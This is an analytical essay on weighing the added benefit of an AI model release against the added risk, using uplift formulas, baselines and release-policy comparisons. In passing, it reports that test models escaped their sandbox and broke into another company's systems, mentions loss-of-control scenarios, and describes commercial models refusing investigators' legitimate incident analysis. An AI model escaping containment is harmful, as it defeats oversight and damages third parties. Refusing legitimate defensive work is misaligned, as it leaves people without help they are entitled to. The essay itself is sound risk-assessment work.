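A good comparison group helps in measuring the benefit a capability adds. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from 718 firms to compare early adopters of AI coding tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. This works if the firms would otherwise have followed similar paths. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies more than 100,000 programmers and matches each adopter with a similarly active programmer from the same week a year earlier. The matches come from a year earlier because programmers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.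 The paper also repeats the analysis for coding tools without AI, to check that the method doesn't find gains where AI could not have caused any.

Without a good comparison group, the estimate can depend heavily on the analyst's choices. METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't easily settle which figure is best, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as disclosed in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

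### Asking users and experts

Surveys are quick and can cover far more kinds of work than a trial, but they are much less reliable about the size of a benefit. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Both answers could be honest, because someone may spend an hour using AI to build a data display that would once have taken a week, even though it matters little to the project. An assessor should therefore ask how much AI increases the value of the work.

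Even those answers may be too high. METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the published work of only two, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

Experts can make the same mistake. The economists and machine-learning researchers in the table above had detailed information about the trial and still got the direction of the effect wrong. The result of a biology trial also surprised most experts and skilled forecasters, according to METR (2026). Expert estimates are still useful when no better evidence exists, provided the assessor gives them a wide range and replaces them when data arrive.

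### From test score to social outcome

Even a sound measurement may fall far short of showing a benefit to society. A better test score helps hospitals only if the model also performs better on their software, they adopt it, they fix the bugs it finds, and criminals would otherwise have exploited those bugs.

Suppose a country's hospital software contains 1,000 critical bugs. In a test, the new model finds 90% of such bugs and the existing scanners find 80%, which suggests the model would find 100 more bugs than the scanners.

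| Step | Assumption | Extra bugs that still count |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | The model finds 90% of bugs, and scanners find 80% | 100 |
| Performance | Half the advantage survives on real hospital software | 50 |
| Adoption | Hospitals with 60% of these bugs use the model | 30 |
| Action taken | Those hospitals fix half of the extra bugs | 15 |
| Harm averted | Criminals would have exploited one in five of those | 3 |

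Preventing the exploitation of three bugs in hospital software may well be worthwhile, but it is not the same benefit as finding 100 bugs. The table also shows which steps reduce the benefit. If the software's supplier ran the model and sent its fixes to every hospital, the adoption step would no longer reduce the benefit, and the final figure would rise from three to five.

The existing alternative has to go through the same steps. If technicians have time to fix only 400 bugs and existing scanners already report 800, finding more bugs adds nothing unless the new ones are more dangerous than those the technicians would otherwise have fixed.

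Researchers have observed losses at several of these steps. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of test scores, met the standard it expects of employees. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers who adopted the full range of AI coding tools saved 180% more code changes, but worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. Total use of new apps did not rise in any of the four app marketplaces they studied. Chen and Stratton found that coding agents raised lines of code by 30% but produced no significant increase in firms' finished work, partly because colleagues needed longer to review the extra code. Their data rule out a rise of more than 12% in finished work.

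The marketplace result is the hardest to interpret. It doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, and good new apps may take time to find an audience. People might also be switching to apps that suit them better without using apps more overall. Demirer and colleagues found little support for the switching explanation, since a growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience.

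### Benefits that trials miss

Following one use from test to outcome can also undervalue a capability. A trial measures the outcomes its designers chose, among the people they recruited, while it runs. It can miss that a model saves money or time, reaches people whom existing tools don't, or helps millions of people a little. It can also miss benefits that take years to appear or come from uses nobody predicted.

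Savings are the easiest benefit to include. An interim analysis of the Swedish trial found that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. That would be a benefit even if screening with AI found only as many cancers as screening without it. The size of the benefit depends on how radiologists use the time saved and what the AI system costs, and the researchers have not yet studied cost-effectiveness.

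Measuring the benefit of speed requires similar care. If a model finds 80 bugs in one day instead of 30 days, it removes up to 2,320 bug-days of exposure (80 × 29). But if the hospitals install fixes only once a quarter, much of that gain disappears.

When the claimed benefit is wider access, the assessor should estimate it separately for the people whom existing tools don't reach. If a quarter of hospitals never run their scanners, the model's benefit to those hospitals may be close to its gross benefit. The estimate should include only hospitals that would use the model, because one with no staff to run a scanner may also have nobody to act on the model's reports.

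Small benefits spread over many people are hard to observe, but researchers can ask what people would give up to keep a tool. In METR's survey, the median respondent would have sacrificed 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR regards this as weak evidence because answers varied enormously and much of the value goes to employers. It suggests taking AI away from some respondents for a month, so that their answers have consequences, and asking employers too. To measure marginal benefit, researchers should ask how much people would need to be paid to go back to last year's model, rather than to give up AI altogether.

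A delayed benefit can count if the developer explains how it will come about, what will show that it has arrived, and by when. For example, an assessor can check the claim that a capability will cut the median time to fix a critical bug in hospital software from 60 days to 40 within two years, but not the claim that it "speeds up science". The assessor can then weight the benefit by its probability and remove it if the deadline passes without the improvement.

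The remaining benefits are those nobody has thought of. Counting them as zero is too harsh, but the developer shouldn't be free to name any figure. The record of earlier releases could set a limit. Suppose a review of similar models found that uses missing from the launch announcements eventually added between 20% and 50% to the marginal benefit. The assessor could then raise an estimate of 10 extra bugs, or their equivalent in other benefits, to between 12 and 15. A developer who wanted a higher figure would have to explain why this release was different. Only the additional uses count, because people with older models or restricted access discover new uses too. The estimate of marginal risk also needs an allowance for criminal uses that nobody predicted.

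## Measuring the risk a capability adds

In the hospital example, the marginal risk was the 5 extra bugs a quarter that criminals would exploit with the new model. An assessor can't measure that figure by experimenting on real criminals, so they have to estimate it by answering four questions: who might cause the harm, what they would have to do, which tools they already have, and how much better they would do with the model. The answer to the last question is the uplift, the measured improvement in what a given group can do with the capability.

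### Why the answer depends on the attacker

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an attacker's money, expertise, materials and access as rungs of a ladder that must be tall enough before the harm becomes possible. A model adds some of the missing rungs. It might explain uranium enrichment to a novice, who would still lack uranium and centrifuges. A state with a civilian nuclear industry already has the equipment and might benefit from help with the engineering. In cybersecurity, a model can supply far more of what a novice lacks because nearly all the work happens on a computer.

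Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, turn this into arithmetic. They calculate the expected damage from one kind of attack in a year:

expected damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They estimate each factor without AI and then with it, and the difference in expected damage is the marginal risk. The example below applies the formula, with invented figures, to people who break into hospital networks and demand a ransom.

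| | Novices | Criminal groups | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1,000 | 20 | 2 |
| Attempts per attacker a year | 1 | 50 | 5 |
| Chance of success without the model | 0.1% | 2% | 50% |
| Chance of success with the model | 1% | 3% | 51% |
| Damage per success | $50,000 | $1 million | $4 million |
| Expected damage without the model | $50,000 | $20 million | $20 million |
| Expected damage with the model | $500,000 | $30 million | $20.4 million |
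| Marginal risk | $450,000 | $10 million | $400,000 |

The model makes novices ten times as likely to succeed, but criminal groups account for most of the added damage. States barely benefit because they already have skilled staff and good tools. The model could also change the other factors, such as the number of attackers. If easier attacks attracted 10,000 novices instead of 1,000, novices would cause $5 million of expected damage a year. If one successful attack could be catastrophic, as with a pandemic virus, even a tiny chance of success per novice may matter more than anything else in the table.

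The example also shows why the way an assessor expresses uplift matters. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) proposes dividing a person's performance with AI by the same person's performance without it. In the example, this ratio would be 10 for novices, 1.5 for criminal groups and 1.02 for states. The ratio makes it easy to compare tests that use different units, but it doesn't measure the amount of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

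If someone could not do the task at all without AI, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. It is a sensible reason to investigate, but an infinite ratio doesn't show how much AI raises the chance of success, which could go from zero to one in two or from zero to one in a million.

When Murray and colleagues applied their method to nine kinds of cyberattack, they found that AI as of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven. In the other two, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated damage was lower with AI than without it. The largest proportional increase was in phishing (the use of fraudulent emails) by hobbyists. Beyond that, they saw no clear relationship between an attacker's skill and how much AI increased the damage.

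Those results are illustrative, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. Most of the estimates came from language models simulating experts. They predicted that AI tools would hinder highly skilled attackers, but their ranges were suspiciously narrow, which may explain part of the apparent fall in damage. Nine human experts estimated one of the scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies, and their figures for the increase could be more than ten times as high as the simulated ones. AI models have also improved a great deal since the estimates were made. The method is still more useful than the numbers, because anyone who disagrees with a result can identify the factor they would change.

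### How testing for risk differs from testing for benefit

Trials and head-to-head tests that measure benefit can also measure uplift, but researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon. They have to use a safer task that resembles the harmful one and show that performance on the safer task predicts performance on the harmful one. Success at a written task may not carry over to physical work, which has been a prominent problem in biology. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people with ordinary tools, people with the AI system, and the AI system alone. If the system alone does as well as people using it, an attacker's skill makes little difference.

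Errors also have different consequences. A benefit trial that misses a real gain may delay something useful, but a risk trial that misses real uplift may lead a company to release a dangerous model. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want trials large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would cause concern. They also reject "no significant difference" as proof of safety. Suppose a company considers a ratio of 2 dangerous, and its trial finds a ratio of 1.2 with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 3. The estimate is below the danger threshold, but the trial hasn't ruled out dangerous uplift because the interval extends above 2.

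An assessor must also decide how much of the model an attacker can use. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to its dangerous capabilities, either by getting round the safeguards or by modifying an open model. For a monitored service with working safeguards, that assumption overstates the residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards are applied). But Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed model is safe just because it is closed, since users can sometimes defeat its safeguards too.

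For some risks, there is no existing tool to compare with because the attacker is the model itself. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no baseline in the usual sense. All of the risk in these scenarios is marginal when compared with a world without such systems.

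### The consistency test

After estimating both benefit and risk, an assessor can check for a biased comparison by asking whether existing tools that make the added benefit small also make the added risk small. When a developer says that criminals could do the harm anyway, the assessor can ask whether existing tools also provide the benefit.

In the hospital example, existing tools already find 80 of the 90 bugs, or 89% of the gross benefit. But they let criminals exploit only 4 of the 9 bugs they would exploit with the model, or 44%. If existing tools helped criminals as much as they help hospitals, criminals would already be exploiting 8 of the 9, and the marginal risk would be 1 instead of 5. Anyone who uses these figures to argue against release should be able to explain the difference. Otherwise, they may have just assumed that hospitals use existing tools better than criminals do.

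There are three good explanations for such a gap.

Sometimes defenders have an alternative that attackers lack. Suppose the existing scanners work only with an administrator's access to the hospital's network. A new model that finds the same bugs from outside would add little for the hospital but a lot for criminals. When Kapoor and colleagues rated the risk from automated bug-finding as low, they assumed that defenders would still have better access to the best tools. An assessor should check whether the release itself would undermine that assumption.

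**The capability removes a need for skill.** A model that writes exploits may save an experienced security engineer an hour, but it gives a new ability to a criminal who could never write one. The fake sexual images that Kapoor and colleagues examined followed this pattern. But a small hospital with no security engineer may gain as much as the unskilled criminal, so the assessor needs to estimate how many people on each side lack the skill and would use the model.

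**The capability works at a scale that only attackers exploit.** A hospital administrator who writes 20 emails a day gains little from a model that can write 100,000 personalised ones, but a fraudster can use them all. In other cases, scale helps defenders more. Kapoor and colleagues argue that analysing warning signs at machine speed favours defenders because they have better access to their own systems.

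These explanations can also support release. If criminals already share stolen passwords and ready-made attack tools, while small hospitals have neither scanners nor anyone to run them, the model would add a large benefit and little risk. Anyone who claims that benefit and risk differ, whether to support release or oppose it, has to say which explanation applies and give evidence for it.

### OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss

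OpenAI's August 2025 paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* described how the company assessed gpt-oss, its open-weight model, before release. OpenAI tried to find out how capable someone with bad intentions could make the model in biology and cybersecurity, and compared the result with existing closed and open models.

| Compared with | Result for gpt-oss at its most dangerous |
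|---|---|
| OpenAI's closed model o3 | Less capable than o3, which was itself below the "High" level in OpenAI's safety framework for both biology and cybersecurity |
| Existing open models | Possibly a marginal increase in biological capability, but no substantial advance |

OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

The comparison with o3 limits how dangerous gpt-oss could be, because if o3 was below the High level, a weaker model should be too. But it doesn't show that releasing gpt-oss added no risk. OpenAI can monitor o3 users and cut off their access, but it can't do either to someone who has downloaded gpt-oss. The comparison with open models comes closer to measuring marginal risk, because attackers could already download those models and remove their safeguards. Neither comparison measures uplift directly, since OpenAI didn't test what people could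 do with the models.

Under the consistency test, if existing open models are the reason to consider the added risk small, the benefit should also be measured against them. The benefit could still be large, because a new open model might be much better than existing ones at office work or programming without being much better at biology. The assessor should therefore apply the test to one capability at a time.

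### When a competitor's model is the baseline

If a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a company might reason that criminals will use that model anyway, so its own stricter safeguards only inconvenience honest customers. Williams and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in October 2025, found provisions in several companies' safety frameworks that could allow this reasoning. They argue that a company would have to establish three things before relying on it.

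1. The rival's model really is as capable. Companies find it hard enough to judge their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it applied stronger safeguards without having determined whether the model required them. For a rival's model, a company may have only public claims and test scores that aren't comparable with its own.
2. The rival's safeguards really are weaker. Some safeguards aren't visible from outside, and a rival may keep them secret for security reasons. Two different methods may also give equal protection.
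3. Weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk.

The third is the hardest to show. For deliberate misuse, it depends on whether the rival's model is a substitute, meaning that it gives the particular attacker roughly the same capability. Williams and colleagues point out that the attacker would have to know about the rival's model and be able to switch to it easily. A criminal who uses a famous chatbot may never have heard of a more permissive competitor, or may not know how to run an open model. The attacker would also have to gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues think this unlikely because different models have different strengths.

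Accidents are different because a second system with the same fault adds its own risk. A chatbot that sometimes gives dangerous medical advice endangers its users, however many people another chatbot has already harmed in the same way. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues give the example of two models that each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster. Having both roughly doubles the probability compared with having one, and the models might also interact in ways that make things worse.

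The argument still allows some comparisons with competitors. If an equally capable open model is well known, easy to run and already popular with criminals, another company's safeguards against the same misuse may well achieve little. Williams and colleagues want more scrutiny of this baseline, and under their argument, the burden of proof falls on the company that wants to weaken its safeguards.

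### How small increases accumulate

A baseline that includes every model already released rises with each new release. Suppose criminals start out exploiting 4 bugs in hospital systems a quarter, and AI companies agree to release a model only if it would let criminals exploit at most one more a quarter than they could with the models already available.

| Releases so far | Bugs exploited a quarter | Added by the latest release | Added since the start |
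|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 14 | 1 | 10 |

Every release passes, but criminals end up exploiting more than three times as many bugs. A company whose model would add three exploited bugs could also evade the rule by releasing three successive versions that add one each. With more companies, the total rises faster. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, calls this "risk creep" in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025).

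One remedy is a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023. If the companies allowed a total increase of 5 over the starting level, the sixth release would fail. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers did not consistently say whether their baseline included existing AI models, and recommended that they do so. It also urged them to be ready to reduce the combined risk from all models by the time that risk became unacceptable.

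Another remedy is an absolute limit on harm, whatever its source. Ziosi and colleagues cite examples from other industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable. An absolute limit also leaves room for another useful model when defences improve, for example if hospitals fix their bugs faster and criminals exploit fewer.

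Both remedies have drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a fixed standard could hold back careful developers while others go ahead, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. Once other companies' models have added as much risk as a fixed baseline allows, the baseline could block a new model that adds much benefit and no further risk. An absolute limit has the same problems, and it also requires someone to estimate the total risk, which is harder than estimating a difference in risk.

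Benefits accumulate across releases, as risks do. Ten releases might each add one exploited bug but also each help hospitals find twenty others. Accumulated risk alone therefore does not show that the releases were a mistake, but someone still has to compare the total benefit with the total risk, as well as judge each release separately.

### The dispute over marginal risk

Defenders of marginal risk argue that it measures what a decision changes. If a company withholds a model that attackers can easily replace, it prevents little harm and denies everyone else the benefit. An estimate of total risk doesn't show this, because it includes harm that would happen whatever the company did. Marginal risk is also easier to measure. Williams and colleagues note that catastrophes are rare and evidence about them is poor, which makes the probability of disaster hard to estimate, but researchers may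 still be able to compare two models. Kapoor and colleagues showed that asking what a model adds can also reveal that people who seem to disagree about its danger are making different assumptions about existing tools or defences.

Critics reply that a company can use the concept of added risk to excuse a danger it helped create. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, accept comparisons with ordinary tools such as web search, but call it a "slippery slope" to judge new open models against earlier ones. Developers can't withdraw open weights, so one reckless release raises the baseline permanently. Raman and colleagues want limits with a margin of safety, and suggest that the limit for open models might be halfway to the level of a human expert. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that if companies also include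 in the baseline the risk they expect from competitors' future models, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

The critics also have a moral argument, which Williams and colleagues illustrate with an example. A worker is exposed to asbestos in five mines, and exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill even without that owner's mine, so each one's marginal contribution is zero. Some courts would still hold all five liable. If every AI company reasons as the mine owners do, none may accept responsibility for a harm that together they caused and could have prevented.

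Demanding evidence of marginal risk could also delay regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes a camp that generally wants to avoid highly committal policies without compelling evidence, and discusses a proposal from that camp to make research on marginal risk an early milestone. Waiting for this research is reasonable if the evidence is likely to arrive in time. But a trial can take longer than the time between model releases, and the lack of a measurement doesn't show that the risk is low.

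The critics are right that marginal risk can't determine how much total risk society should accept. But most of their objections concern a baseline that keeps rising, and subtracting a baseline risk can be compatible with a strict standard. European transport regulation uses a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the best existing ones. GAMAB also compares risk with a baseline, but it allows no increase, so no added risk accumulates.

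A company can report both the risk that its release adds to what is available now and the combined increase in risk since a fixed date. The first is the figure to compare with the marginal benefit, provided both are measured against the same baseline.

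## Weighing added benefit against added risk

Once an assessor has measured a release's marginal benefit and marginal risk against the same baseline, the basic decision rule is a subtraction:

net value = marginal benefit − marginal expected harm − cost of irreversibility

The last term is the loss from being unable to undo the decision, as when a developer publishes open weights. The assessor calculates the net value of each release option and then compares the options with one another. A positive value means only that an option is better than withholding the model.

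The table below applies the rule to the hospital example over one year, with invented values. Each extra bug that defenders find is worth $0.5 million, so the ten extra bugs they find each quarter with open weights are worth $20 million a year. Vetted teams with restricted access would find eight of the ten. Defender-first release means six months of restricted access followed by open weights.

| $ million over one year | Marginal benefit | Marginal expected harm | Cost of irreversibility | Net value |
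|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted access | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| Defender-first release | 18 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Open weights | 20 | 12 | 4 | 4 |

Open weights are better than releasing nothing, but they are worth $10 million less than restricted access. This ranking depends on how many hospitals the vetted teams can help. If the teams found only two of the ten extra bugs, open weights would be worth the most at $4 million, compared with $3 million for defender-first release and $2 million for restricted access.

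The harm column needs a separate estimate for each option. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) suggests estimating the harm from a public API and multiplying it by a factor for each other form of release. The factor is below 1 for restricted access and can exceed 1 for open weights. If a public API would add $8 million of expected harm in the hospital example, factors of 0.25 and 1.5 would give the $2 million and $12 million in the table. The paper's own factors are illustrative, and there is less evidence behind this step than behind its estimate of the total damage from cybercrime.

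### The break-even probability

Because the chance of a catastrophe is so hard to estimate, an assessor can instead ask how large it would have to be to cancel out the benefit:

break-even probability = marginal benefit ÷ size of the harm

Suppose the catastrophe is an attack that shuts hospitals across the country and costs $2 billion. Ten extra bugs a quarter are worth $5 million, or 0.25% of that cost. If the release raises the chance of such an attack by more than 0.25 percentage points a quarter, the expected harm exceeds the benefit. An assessor who used the gross benefit, 90 bugs worth $45 million, would set the threshold at 2.25 percentage points, nine times too high.

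Even 0.25% is too high if the release does other damage. If the 5 extra bugs that criminals exploit cost $0.4 million each, the net benefit falls to $3 million and the break-even probability to 0.15%. It falls further if the developer could offer restricted access instead. Compared with that option, open weights would provide the benefit of only two more bugs, worth $1 million, which justifies raising the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.05 percentage points.

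All these results depend on invented values, so the assessor should vary them.

| Value of each extra bug | $0.5 billion harm | $2 billion harm | $10 billion harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 million | 0.2% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| $0.5 million | 1% | 0.25% | 0.05% |
| $1 million | 2% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The highest figure is 200 times the lowest, but the calculation can still settle some cases. The benefit outweighs the risk under every assumption in the table if the evidence puts the added chance well below 0.01%, and under none of them if the chance is above 2%. Between those values, people who disagree can use the table to identify which number they disagree about.

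Benefit and risk must also cover the same period. A benefit of $5 million a quarter is $20 million a year, so the break-even probability is 1% a year. An assessor who compared an annual risk of 0.8% with the quarterly threshold would wrongly reject the release. A short period can also leave out some harms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a twelve-month limit fits the business calendar but could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

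### Whom restriction delays

Developers often justify restricting a model on the grounds that it gives defenders more time. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, asks which groups have to wait. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may steal the model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign equivalent. The maintainers and small organisations that defend most software often can't get access in these ways. Opportunistic attackers would use a public model but wouldn't go to much trouble to find a substitute for a restricted one.

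Commey describes how quickly each group finds an adequate substitute with a rate per year, λS for sophisticated adversaries and λD for defenders. The calculation assumes that a group's chance of finding a substitute in the next month does not depend on how long it has been looking. For a group with rate λ, the average wait is then 1/λ years, and the chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Commey's illustrative starting values are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

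Immediate release gives the capability to everyone, including people who would have found a substitute anyway. The expected capability it adds for a group at time t is therefore

q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to that group. The table shows the result after one year in three cases. The rates in the first are Commey's starting values, with usefulness set equal, and the other two are Commey's counterexamples.

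| Case | λS | λD | q for adversaries | q for defenders | Added for adversaries | Added for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversaries find substitutes faster | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Defenders find substitutes faster | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| The model is far more useful for attack | 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

In the first case, restriction takes more capability from defenders than from adversaries, because a larger share of adversaries would have found a substitute within the year. In the second, it mostly holds back adversaries. In the third, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is so useful to them that releasing it still helps them more than it helps defenders.

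Restrictions on AI models can delay defenders. In July 2026, after OpenAI's test models had broken into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's investigators tried to analyse the attack with models from commercial providers. Those models refused requests that contained the attackers' commands and code. The investigators completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines. Commey notes that nobody has measured how often such refusals occur or how long they delay an investigation.

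But adding more capability to defenders than to attackers isn't enough to make release worthwhile. Suppose one unit of capability prevents $10 million of damage when defenders have it and causes $8 million when sophisticated adversaries do. In the first case, release prevents about $5 million of damage and causes about $3.1 million, for a net gain of $1.9 million. Now include opportunistic attackers, who almost never find substitutes, so release gives them nearly all of the model's usefulness. If they do $3 million of damage with it, the gain becomes a loss of $1.1 million. Even without them, an irreversibility cost of more than $1.9 million would result in a net loss.

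### When a head start works

Defender-first release is meant to get round this problem, but early access protects nobody until defenders have put it to use. Commey calculates the chance that they manage this before sophisticated adversaries find a substitute and before the public release:

chance of success = μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

Here μ is the yearly rate at which the selected defenders turn access into working protection, and τ is the length of the window in years. The first part is the chance that defenders finish before the adversaries if the window never closes. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

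If μ = 0.5, λS = 4 and τ = 1, defenders need two years on average, adversaries need three months, and the window lasts a year. The first part of the formula is 0.5/4.5, or 0.111, and the second is 0.989, so the chance of success is about 0.110. Keeping the window open forever would raise it only to 0.111. If defenders worked as fast as adversaries, with μ = 4, the same one-year window would succeed about half the time. A developer planning such a release may therefore gain more from helping defenders install fixes than from extending the window. The formula also somewhat overstates the chance of success, since it ignores faulty fixes and the possibility that a selected defender leaks the model.

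Commey's full comparison adds up each policy's benefits over time, then subtracts the harm and a one-time penalty for irreversibility. It covers 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, and each of the four policies is best in some of them.

| Policy | Share of settings in which it is best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with default safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window, then public release | 31.3% |
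| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

Commey chose the ranges to illustrate competing effects and didn't estimate them from data, so a policy that is best in 43.6% of the settings doesn't have a 43.6% chance of being right. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of settings with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones.

How the results change with each input is more informative. Controlled access is best in 2.5% of settings in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse, and in 38.2% in the highest. Its share falls from 31.5% to 6.5% as the broad benefits of wider release, such as privacy, competition and local control, increase. Commey's starting values for these benefits are 0.34 a year for open weights with safeguards and 0.08 for controlled access, and Commey identifies the ordering of these benefits as the most consequential structural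 assumption. The calculation was designed to examine delay, but it depends heavily on a marginal benefit that nobody has measured.

Defender-first release looks much stronger in *The Oracle's Gambit*, where it was the best choice in 80% to 95% of random draws, depending on which new model the developer was releasing. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected defenders first under Project Glasswing, the best defender-only window was 24 weeks. But in that game, adversaries cannot obtain the new capability until the window closes, and the developer cannot choose to restrict access permanently. The draws also varied only the estimates of what each AI model could do, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with Commey's. A developer relying on the more favourable result needs evidence that adversaries would have to wait.

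### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

Suppose open weights would bring a net gain of $10 million a year for ten years if hospitals' defences hold, and a net loss of $8 million a year if they don't. Both outcomes are equally likely, and after one year everyone will know which is true, whether or not the developer has released the model.

| $ million over ten years | Defences hold | Defences fail | Expected value |
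|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way to withdraw | 100 | −80 | 10 |
| Release now, and withdraw after a year if defences fail | 100 | −8 | 46 |
| Wait a year, then release only if defences hold | 90 | 0 | 45 |

Releasing now has a positive expected value, but waiting is worth $35 million more. The cost of irreversibility is the $36 million difference between the first two rows. An assessor who calculates harm as if the developer could stop it after a year must subtract that amount separately. If the harm estimate already includes all ten years of losses, subtracting the $36 million would count it twice.

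*Metis AI* (2026) credits the economists Arrow and Fisher with showing in 1974 that the ability to act differently as new information emerges has a value of its own, which a one-off calculation tends to miss. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies this idea to companies adopting AI and concludes that a firm should generally want more than a positive expected return before making an irreversible investment. It also cautions that waiting has this value only if the decision-maker will have a real choice later and can limit losses in the meantime.

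Waiting also has drawbacks. If nobody learned anything during the year, the developer in the example would face the same gamble with nine years left instead of ten, and the gamble's expected value would fall from $10 million to $9 million. Some facts can also be learned only by using the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting, which delays the gains, from learning by doing, which may entrench a dangerous technology. They prove that, in their model, a regulator unsure how a firm learns gets the best guaranteed result by capping how fast the firm can expand the technology and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. In their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), the equivalent policy was a tax on risky research combined with a hard limit on experimentation.

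A speed limit works better for restricted access, which a developer can widen in stages, than for open weights, which anyone can copy from the first day. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where to set the limit or who should enforce it. They also do not always favor delay. They consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal.

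Withholding a model can also close off options. In climate economics, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds that delaying emissions cuts can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but that acting early is better when learning is slow and tipping points are close. Withholding a defensive tool can be like delaying those cuts. If criminals already have a substitute, they may steal patient records from hospitals during the delay, and nobody can make those records private again.

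### When nobody knows the probability

Sometimes the experts' range for the added chance of catastrophe is so wide that it includes the break-even probability. More research may narrow the range, but the decision may have to come first. Suppose open weights could add from 0.01% to 1% a quarter to the chance of the $2 billion attack, and restricted access could add a tenth as much. For simplicity, the example leaves out ordinary break-ins and irreversibility.

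| $ million a quarter | Marginal benefit | Net value at the low end of the range | Net value at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | 4 | 3.98 | 2 |
| Open weights | 5 | 4.8 | −15 |

If the risk is low, restricted access gives up about $0.8 million. If the risk is high, it avoids a $17 million loss. Accepting the smaller loss to avoid the larger one makes sense even if a developer doesn't know the true probability. The answer would be different if vetted teams found few of the bugs, because restricting access would then give up most of the benefit.

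Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), takes a similar approach. Its 2001 guide to how it makes decisions, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, recommends working from a credible scenario when there is too little evidence for a normal risk assessment. The scenario can range from the most likely worst case to the worst possible one, depending on how much is uncertain. For example, inspectors may assume that a suspected carcinogen does cause cancer. HSE demands stricter precautions as uncertainty grows, particularly if the harm would be irreversible, and considers a ban if the benefits can't justify the risks. But it warns against "paralysis by analysis", using the need for more information as an excuse to put off a decision.

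### Who gains and who is harmed

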